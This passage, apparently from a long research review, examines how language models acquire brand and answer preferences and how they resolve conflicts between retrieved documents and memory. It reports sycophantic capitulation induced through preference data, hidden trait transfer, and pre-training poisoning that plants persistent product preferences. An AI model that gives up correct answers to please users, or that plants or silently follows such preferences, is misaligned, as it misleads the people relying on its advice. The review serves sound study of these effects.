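The smallest dose, about half a million tokens out of 52 billion, shifted the base model's preference by 11 points. Increasing the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing, so the preference doesn't grow in proportion to the number of mentions. The passages named both companies but usually named the favoured one more often, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of praise from the effect of repetition.

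Fine-tuning on ordinary examples removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' models, leaving 2.7 points in the largest. In an earlier experiment with pairs such as HP and Epson printers, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that a preference planted in 0.1% of the text persisted through fine-tuning and preference optimization. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and counted any measurable effect as persistence. The 2.7 points in Graf and colleagues' largest model might also count as persistence by that standard.

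A direct test for recommendations would train two models on text that differs only in how many neutral mentions a brand receives, and then ask both models what to buy. None of these experiments does that or shows whether a contradicting document is less likely to change a model's preference when the preferred name is frequent. Frequency is unlikely to explain every preference, since Parikh's models recommend Brooks over Nike even though Brooks is probably the rarer name in their training text.

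## How much does later training change the preference?

If the brands' frequency in the training text doesn't explain why models recommend Brooks over Nike, post-training might. Developers sometimes retrain a model to correct a bias, but ordinary assistant training can also change a preference unintentionally.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the developer's example answers more probable, token by token, much as pre-training does with its corpus. If many of the examples recommend Nike, the model should learn to recommend Nike.

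Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used form of preference optimization. For each request *x*, the data contain a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>. Training compares the current model, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π<sub>ref</sub>. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For one pair it is

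loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *x*)) − log (π(*y*<sub>r</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>r</sub> | *x*)) ] ).

Each ratio is an answer's current probability divided by its probability when the stage began. The constant β scales the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

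The loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. It can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops further. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. The same weights produce all of the model's answers, so training on a pair about essay writing can change what the model recommends to a runner.

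### Naming, choosing, recommending and picking

Besides asking the panel of 102 models to name or pick a brand, Parikh asked them to choose or recommend one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories. For web browsers, for example, models most often named Chrome but most often picked Firefox. The named brands are market leaders, while most of the picked brands are niche or specialist.

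Changing "name" to "choose" altered the most common brand in 14% of categories, and changing it to "recommend" altered it in 38%. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because two halves of the "name" answers agreed on the most common brand in every category. Rewording the request for a recommendation mattered less. When Parikh tried two other wordings on 14 of the models, the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories.

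The answer format also has an effect. Dropping the instruction to give only one name changed the most common recommendation in about a third of categories but hardly affected naming. When asked in a single question which brand it would pick, without that instruction, the model named no brand in 58% of replies.

Some assistants state a personal pick without being asked for one, so requesting one is less artificial than it may seem. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to consumer chatbots. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. They also found that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources for the same question. Results collected through developer interfaces, as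 Parikh's were, may therefore differ from what shoppers see.

### Following the pick through training

Parikh tested each training stage separately in three open models, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Pre-training had already linked the recommended brand to advice. In all three base models, replacing "name" with "can you recommend" raised the odds of the brand that the wider panel recommends relative to the brand it names.

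Fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions but mostly did not change which brand they picked. If anything, its examples would have favoured the market leaders. Parikh counted which brand came first in answers to recommendation requests in the 26 relevant categories. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, the commonly named brand came first 43 times and the commonly picked one 8 times. In Tulu 3's data, the counts were 16 and 2.

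The pick then moved by 11 to 24 points during DPO in all three pipelines. The preference data contained almost no brand examples that could have taught this directly. The commonly named brand came first in 5 chosen and 5 rejected answers in OLMo 3's data, and in 10 chosen and 11 rejected answers in Tulu 3's. These counts are tiny for datasets of this size, and too evenly split between chosen and rejected answers to teach a model to avoid Nike. The change also went beyond brands, with models switching from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce.

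The picked brand was the base model's second choice for naming in only two or three of the 26 categories, which suggests that DPO does not simply promote whatever the base model ranked second.

How clearly the shift shows depends on how Parikh measured it. In one check, each model picked from lists that it had written at the SFT stage. Parikh read the probabilities of the possible picks directly and also sampled five written answers per list. The table shows how often the pick was the panel's preferred brand:

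| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Probabilities | 37% | 51% | 50% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Written answers | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Probabilities | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Written answers | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Probabilities | 45% | 58% | 58% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Written answers | 46% | 61% | 61% |

The measures agree fairly well in the other two models, but the choices in OLMo 3 7B's written answers hardly changed until reinforcement learning. Since users see the written answers, the case that DPO is the decisive stage is weaker for this model.

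The direct answer to "can you recommend" shifted similarly. DPO multiplied the odds of the picked brand over the named one, relative to the same odds for "name", by about 1.4 in OLMo 3 7B, 2.1 in Tulu 3 and 2.5 in OLMo 3.1 32B. In OLMo 3.1 32B, these relative odds had already risen a lot during fine-tuning, although its picks from a list had not shifted much at that stage.

The three pipelines all come from the Allen Institute for AI, and the two OLMo pipelines are closely related, so they are not independent evidence. The questions were also very short, and the models might recommend a different brand to a shopper who describes a budget or an injury.

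### The judge-model hypothesis

If the preference data contain almost no brands, something other than brand mentions must explain the change. Parikh suspects that it comes from the judge models, which decide which of two answers counts as better. If a judge tends to prefer answers that sound expert or discerning, DPO could train the model to share that preference through answers about cooking or history. The model might then favour a specialist shoe brand because that choice also sounds discerning.

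The evidence is partial. A GPT model judged all of Tulu 3's preference pairs, and Parikh found some support for the hypothesis in that pipeline. Half of OLMo 3's pairs had no judge, and an answer from Qwen 3 32B was simply labelled better than one from a much smaller model. Parikh checked whether DPO moved the OLMo models towards the brands that Qwen 3 32B prefers, and found changes of −4 points for the 7B model and +3 for the 32B model, neither distinguishable from zero. The judged half could still have changed the models' preferences. A stronger test would have judges with different brand preferences label the same pairs, train a separate model on each set of labels, and compare the brands the trained models pick.

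Other experiments show that preference data can pass on a trait that no single example displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate in OLMo 3 7B from 12% to 32%, although the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. With only the Qwen pairs, the rate was 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%.

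In that case, the trait came mainly from the models that wrote the answers. Training only on the judged half of the data produced less than half of the full increase, and during DPO the official Tulu 3 model became slightly less prone to giving in. Blank and colleagues therefore show that hidden transfer is possible, but they do not show that judges cause it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. Its method selects pairs from ordinary preference data by how well they fit a hidden instruction, and DPO on those pairs strengthened the corresponding trait more than DPO on random pairs did. A judge also affects training by selection, but it chooses the better answer in each pair rather than which pairs to include.

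Bhatia and colleagues seem to contradict Parikh, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as a large change. Bhatia and colleagues tracked whether models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration, and concluded that fine-tuning sets these stances and that standard preference training barely alters them. In their DPO results for abortion, immigration and climate change, the probability of a neutral stance fell by 10 to 13 points, which they count as minimal. Parikh's smallest shift in brand picks is 11 points, though the scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Stances shifted much more when Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers clearly disagreed.

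### Why different models give the same answers

The models in Parikh's panel tend to recommend the same product, and their answers also converge when no product is involved. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", and 95% of the answers to that request were "oak". In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of model answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. Word frequency doesn't explain which answer is most common. Of all the answers the models gave in a category, the most common one was also the most frequent word in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories.

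Here fine-tuning made the largest difference. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the panel's most common answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO. Part of the increase reflects learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh instead compared the probabilities of the panel's top answers, the base models already gave the most common one the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

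Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they tested. The model still favoured certain metaphors, such as time as a river. Adding a single example of the favourite metaphor for each topic raised its share to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but five to seven copies did. Without any fine-tuning, the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help."

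Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies uniformity that pre-training has already created. They tested only metaphors on five topics, and they used far less fine-tuning data than a commercial assistant receives. They also found that the most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant. They suggest that base models may hold several strong associations, which different prompts or training data bring out. This would fit the Nike and Brooks example, with one association for naming a brand and another for giving advice.

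The stage at which answers become more alike also depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares two OLMo 3 assistants. "Think" writes out its reasoning and learned from two teacher models, while "Instruct" answers directly and learned from a broader set of sources. The table shows how much diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

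| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The developers fine-tuned Instruct from the already fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss of diversity at SFT includes a partial recovery. Models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they were much less accurate. The uniformity that users see therefore also depends on later training, even if the base model already favours the answers that later become dominant.

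These results are compatible with a shift in brand picks during DPO, because diversity measures how widely answers spread, not which answer is the top one. Either can change without the other. For example, a model's top answer can switch from Chrome to Firefox while its answers stay equally varied.

### When the product is the model itself

Parikh also found that models favour their own company's assistant. Experiments on older models suggest that training is only part of the explanation. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with either "GPT" or "Gemini". In ChatGPT, 98% of its choices favoured GPT. Through the developer interface, where no instruction identified the model, only 53% did.

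When Lehr and colleagues told the model through that interface that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. Its preference between OpenAI and Google changed in the same way. The favoured name therefore depended heavily on one sentence telling the model its identity, which companies normally include in the hidden instructions of their consumer products. A test without that sentence could miss a bias that every user of the product encounters.

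### Is "pre-training bias" the right name?

The term "pre-training bias" fits fairly well for the brand a model names, because base models usually already rank the common answer first and fine-tuning makes them give it more consistently. The term is only partly right for the brand a model recommends. Pre-training links Brooks or Firefox to advice, but later training strongly influences whether that link determines the recommendation. DPO accounts for much of the shift in the three pipelines Parikh could inspect.

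Some preferences seem to begin after pre-training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, asking each to produce numbers. Only the tuned versions avoided round numbers, and a base model's preferences didn't predict which numbers its tuned version would favour.

A preference that a model acquires during post-training may still come from a different model's pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during preference training. Their values differed systematically depending on the base model they were built on, even when the researchers trained them on the same data. If the judge-model hypothesis is right, a recommendation could reflect what a judge learned from its own training text and passed on through its choices.

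A user can't tell from the answer which of these origins a preference has, and an assistant with web access may not look for outside evidence. In Parikh's spot check of 42 cases, a model that could search the web never did, so its recommendations came entirely from preferences already in its weights.

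## When a document contradicts the model's memory, which wins?

Even when an assistant retrieves a document, its answer may still come from memory. Researchers mostly study this with questions of fact.

### The standard experiment

The researcher first asks the model a question without any document, such as what the capital of Poland is, and keeps the question if the model reliably answers Warsaw. The researcher then gives the model the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and repeats the question. The model followed the document if it answers London and its memory if it answers Warsaw.

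A model is often right to follow the document over its memory. Testing it with a false sentence makes the two sources easy to tell apart, but also makes following the document look like a mistake. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the football world champions. If a document reports that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, the model should change its answer.

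Many studies summarise their results with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + document answers).

Suppose a model answers Warsaw 30 times, London 50 times and something else 20 times. The ratio of Warsaw answers to Warsaw and London answers combined is 30/80, or 37.5%. It leaves out the 20 other answers, so it can hide how often the contradiction leads the model to give neither answer.

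### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names in passages. For example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, after fine-tuning them to answer questions from a passage. Models fine-tuned on general questions gave the original answer instead of the one in the passage up to 20% of the time, and models fine-tuned on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. On questions like those from fine-tuning, the memorization ratio (how often a model gave the original answer rather than the substitute) rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

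Much of this memory came from fine-tuning, not pre-training. In one model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that set. The fine-tuning also used passages found by a search system, and some of them did not contain the answer. Models fine-tuned only with passages that contained the answer relied much less on memory, so the others had probably learned that passages could be useless.

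Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, questions without giving them any evidence. They then had ChatGPT write fluent passages that contradicted each model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the only evidence was two passages contradicting its original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%.

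The same eight models kept their memorized answers much more often when Xie and colleagues only swapped names, so the type of text explains much of the apparent contradiction. A swap leaves traces of the original fact. If London replaces Washington as the US capital, the passage may still mention the Washington Monument. The fluent passages were more coherent, but one that moved the French capital to a town called Néma also cited a government website and a royal palace there. The models may have responded to this additional evidence as well as to the smoother writing.

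Xie and colleagues also mixed passages for and against the model's original answer. The table shows the memorization ratio on questions about named entities:

| Passages for memory / against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 / 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 / 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 / 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for memory when evidence is mixed a confirmation bias, but GPT-4's 65.4% is not in itself an error. Two equally strong, opposing passages cancel out under Bayes' rule, so the model's prior should determine its answer. The tested model had also written the first passage supporting its own answer, which may have made it more likely to follow that passage. The effect of order is harder to justify. PaLM 2, a Google model, kept its original answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and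 72.2% when it came last.

### How often models give up a correct answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both ways a model can choose the wrong source. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts, so a dose might be 1.5 or ten times the true one.

| Model | Dropped a correct answer for a wrong document | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct document |
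|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models accepted a false document far more often than they rejected a true one. These documents also contained swapped answers, so a swap doesn't always make a model answer from memory. When a drug dose is altered, the rest of the text may give no clue to the original.

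The percentages depend on the mix of errors, because the models rejected far-fetched changes more often. When asked for the tennis player Whitney Jones's doubles partner, GPT-4o accepted Sandra Gumulya in place of Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". For every 10-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its original answer, it followed the document about 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

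### Thirty-one models and one sentence about Poland

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far such results depend on the model and the prompt. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, the source of the sentence about Poland and London. They used 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added smaller sets for five other relations. The table shows the average share of memory answers and how strongly that share rises with model size, as a Spearman correlation:

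| Relation | Answers from memory | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 7% | 0.81 |

Larger models gave more memory answers in all six relations, partly because they had memorized more facts. Even without a contradicting document, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single book's author, so they had no correct answer in memory to give. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly gave most capitals and official languages. Those two relations are therefore a fairer test of the effect of size, and they show the weakest link between size and memory answers.

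Models also tended to answer from memory more often when the country's name was common. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each name is from a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news, and found a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the true capital in 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the figures were 11% and 9%. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their word counts don't match its training data. Qwen3-32B also rarely answered from memory with this prompt, which limited how large the difference could be.

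Post-training had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six relations, it lowered the share of answers from memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3, raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 5.0 in the Reasoning version. Some individual shifts were larger. For book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but rose by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B.

#### The wording of the question

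After the sentence about London, the researchers either asked for the capital of Poland or had the model continue a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0% of cases with the question and 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The older and smaller GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 percentage points across the five wordings.

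"Of course" may simply make common knowledge a more likely continuation. Even so, a few words can determine whether the same model appears to rely heavily on its memory or hardly at all. The results on country names and post-training cover only the question format, so they might change with another wording.

#### Supporting text, repetition and negation

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the document more often. The median increase was 19 points, and the base model Qwen3-8B went from 39% to 97%. This is the study's most consistent result, and it agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings.

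The argument in the passage may not account for all of the increase. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of choosing the false capital from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points. Repeating the false sentence also raised the rate without adding any information. With a second copy, every Pythia model chose the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases.

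Some small models may have barely processed the claim. When the sentence denied that London was the capital of Poland, Pythia-1B still preferred the denied city in 68% of cases, down from 84% when the sentence asserted the claim. For Pythia-12B, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. So a model that answers "London" is sometimes copying a nearby name rather than using what the document says.

#### Layer by layer

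A language model processes its input through a series of layers. To see where the two answers separate, Fouilhé and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer directly into probabilities for the next token, then compared the probabilities of the false and true capitals. In all the model families tested, a decisive gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not which part of the network produces it. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, may play a role.

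The researchers gave every model plain text without its usual chat format and recorded at most ten tokens of each answer. This made the models comparable, but reasoning models had no room to reason. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the underlying models are than of how a finished assistant would answer.

### The kind of task

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, keeping the contradiction the same and varying the task. The contradiction made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. It reduced accuracy when the model had to work out an answer from the passage, answer from memory alone, or report both views.

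They also varied how plausible the contradiction was. If a model had learned that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one was that a dance party did. When the task was to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

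When models had to answer only from the passage, however, they did not clearly follow plausible passages more than implausible ones. GPT-5.2 still lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible, so its memory affected its answers even when it was supposed to use only the passage.

The drop to 33.7% is less alarming than it looks, because the plausible contradictions came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and the researchers counted only the model's original answer as correct. GPT-5.2 failed to ignore the passage, but it may often have switched from one defensible answer to another.

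A later study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), supports the point about copying. Nine open models turned small sets of facts into sentences. Making the facts false lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models did occasionally use memory instead. Llama 4 Scout was given the false date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the real one, 1620.

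The size of the effect also depended on the grader. The difference was 0.05 with Kimi K3, whose scores agreed well with human scores, and 0.18 on the same sentences with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores agreed less well. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o, which sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was factually false, even though it matched the passage. A study that uses a model as the grader may therefore partly measure the grader's own prior.

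### Do three regimes explain the disagreements?

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that studies disagree because they test different situations. If a model sees only a contradicting document, the document's quality should matter most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, the outcome should depend mainly on how well it knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should largely determine which one the model follows.

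To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each fact was. Each model saw a one-sentence contradiction either alone or after it had given its own answer. The table shows how often it adopted the false answer:

| Model | Alone, least known facts | Alone, best known | After own answer, least known | After own answer, best known |
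|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

As predicted, popularity mattered much more in GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek once the model had given an answer. Gemini changed little, and Llama was already sensitive to popularity when it saw the document alone. Task instructions also shifted the answers, by more than 90 points in some models.

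The comparison is imperfect because the prompt in the conversation also announced that a new source disagreed, and this warning may explain part of the added resistance. The models also got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without a document, so adopting the false answer often did not mean giving up a correct one.

Earlier results don't fit the framework neatly. In *ClashEval*, confidence mattered even though the model saw only one document and had not stated an answer first. The same is true of common country names in 17 of the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. These results could still be consistent with the framework if confidence matters less than document quality in such cases, but Jeripity Venkata never varied document quality, so that central prediction remains untested.

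It can also be unclear in advance which situation applies. In another version of the test, a single message contained both a reminder of the model's earlier answer and the contradiction. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, much as if it had seen the document alone. Jeripity Venkata then suggested that such prompts may belong with the single-document cases, but a category chosen to fit a result can't be used to predict it. The framework made one successful prediction, about popularity after a stated answer, but otherwise mostly sorts findings already known.

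### What the newest models do

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only questions that all five models answered reliably from memory. They took some questions from two older test sets and added their own on psychology, economics and health. For each of their own questions, a language model wrote an article supporting a plausible wrong option.

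In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose documents contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so a user who sees only the answer could miss a conflict described in the reasoning.

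Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The same models had rated the documents' plausibility, so a human expert might rate them differently. Still, the result supports the idea that document quality matters, and it means that models are least likely to warn about the errors that readers would also find hardest to spot.

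Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer without warning. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model did so 69.2% of the time when the retrieved fact was wrong, compared with 26.4% for a Llama model.

For current assistants, the results from Luo and colleagues should replace the percentages from *ClashEval*. They also show that a single plausible document often displaces correct knowledge, but the two studies' questions and documents differ too much to show whether models have become easier or harder to mislead. The T5 results from 2021 are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's results with evidence on both sides have no direct replacement, because the GPT-5.2 test with two opposing passages scored whether the model reported both answers, not which one it chose.

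The table brings together the conditions that shift the balance:

| Condition | Source it strengthens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent text supporting the claim | Document | All 31 models in Fouilhé and colleagues, and the eight in Xie and colleagues |
| Repetition of the claim | Document | All Pythia models, and most clearly useful in Sun and colleagues when the task relies on the passage |
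| More passages making the same claim | Document | *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), with older question-answering models |
| A far-fetched or inconsistent claim | Usually memory | Wu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Luo and colleagues |
| A confident or well-known answer | Memory | Wu and colleagues, and 17 of 31 models in Fouilhé and colleagues |
| A passage that agrees with memory | Memory | Xie and colleagues |
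| The model's own answer earlier in the conversation | Memory | Jeripity Venkata, with almost no effect in Gemini |
| A larger model | Usually memory | Longpre and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues, partly because larger models know more |
| Post-training | Either | Opposite effects in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct |
| Wording of the question | Either | Changes of up to 95 points in Fouilhé and colleagues |

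## What happens inside the model when memory and document disagree?

A model that answers London after reading the false sentence about Poland's capital may still store the fact that the capital is Warsaw. Researchers can measure how much individual parts of the model contribute to each answer, and can change the answer by adjusting those parts while the model runs.

### Two routes to an answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. It also contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time and seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The heads and blocks add their outputs to the list, so the list is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the sum at the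 final token to score every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

Consider the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Feed-forward blocks add stored information about Poland to the running sum at the word "Poland". Later, some heads move that information to the end of the prompt, which raises the score for Warsaw. Other heads copy "London" from the first sentence and raise its score instead. With invented numbers, the contributions at the end of the prompt might be:

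| Part of the model | Score for Warsaw | Score for London |
|---|---|---|
| A head that retrieves the stored fact | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A head that copies from the context | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so Warsaw's lead of 0.5 means odds of e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.6 to 1. Each part adds to or subtracts from the log odds, as an independent piece of evidence does in Bayes' rule. But training determines the size of each shift, which may not match the strength of the evidence.

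When no document contradicts the model's memory, recall also seems to work by addition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts that ask which sport an athlete plays. Some attention heads add support for facts about the athlete, including irrelevant ones, and others add support for many different sports, so the correct sport can receive support from both.

### Turning down one head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads that favour one of the two answers. They used 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the false sentence. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output raised the score of one city relative to the other. They called heads that consistently favoured the true capital "memory heads" and those that consistently favoured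 the false one "in-context heads". They then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various factors and kept the most effective head of each type.

The best memory head was in layer 15 of 24, which fits the later finding by Fouilhé and colleagues that the two answers separate in the second half of the network. When Yu and colleagues multiplied that head's output by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the false sentence rose from 26% to 86.2% across 62,992 prompts. Answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

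Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect, so it pushes against the true capital. In the invented example, switching off the first head would give London a lead of about 12 to 1, while multiplying its output by −0.7 would make that lead about 100 to 1. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally supplies most of the support for the true capital.

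Moving answers towards memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because the feed-forward blocks also store facts. Later work hasn't fully addressed this limitation. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictions within a model's own memory, also intervenes only on attention heads.

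The experiment helps explain why many models answer from memory more often when a country's name is common. In Pythia-1.4B, turning down the memory head removed this pattern. Amplifying the in-context head did not remove it, and worked poorly when the names were common.

The same setting failed on CounterFact, a broader collection of facts that covers, for example, who created the Apple A5 chip. With it, the model gave both the memorized answer and the document's answer less often, and gave more answers that were neither. The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, so the head probably helps retrieve places and doesn't act as a general switch between memory and context.

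### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that an attention head's role can change even when the fact stays the same. They also created ParaConflict, from which Fouilhé and colleagues later took their six kinds of facts and coherent false passages.

Using questions about capitals, they switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2B and identified the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single sentence. With the coherent passage, removing two of those four individually lowered the probability of the false capital, by 0.17 and 0.13, and raised that of the true one, by 0.09 and 0.07. By Yu and colleagues' definition, these two heads favour memory in one prompt and context in the other.

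A head's output depends on what earlier layers have added to the running sum, so a different passage can change what the head retrieves. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified two-layer model that learns two tasks. One task is to recall a fact about a subject, and the other is to repeat the word that followed an earlier cue. A single head in the second layer can learn both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model recalls the fact if

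e<sup>*C*₁</sup> · *C*₃ < e<sup>*C*₂</sup> · *C*₄,

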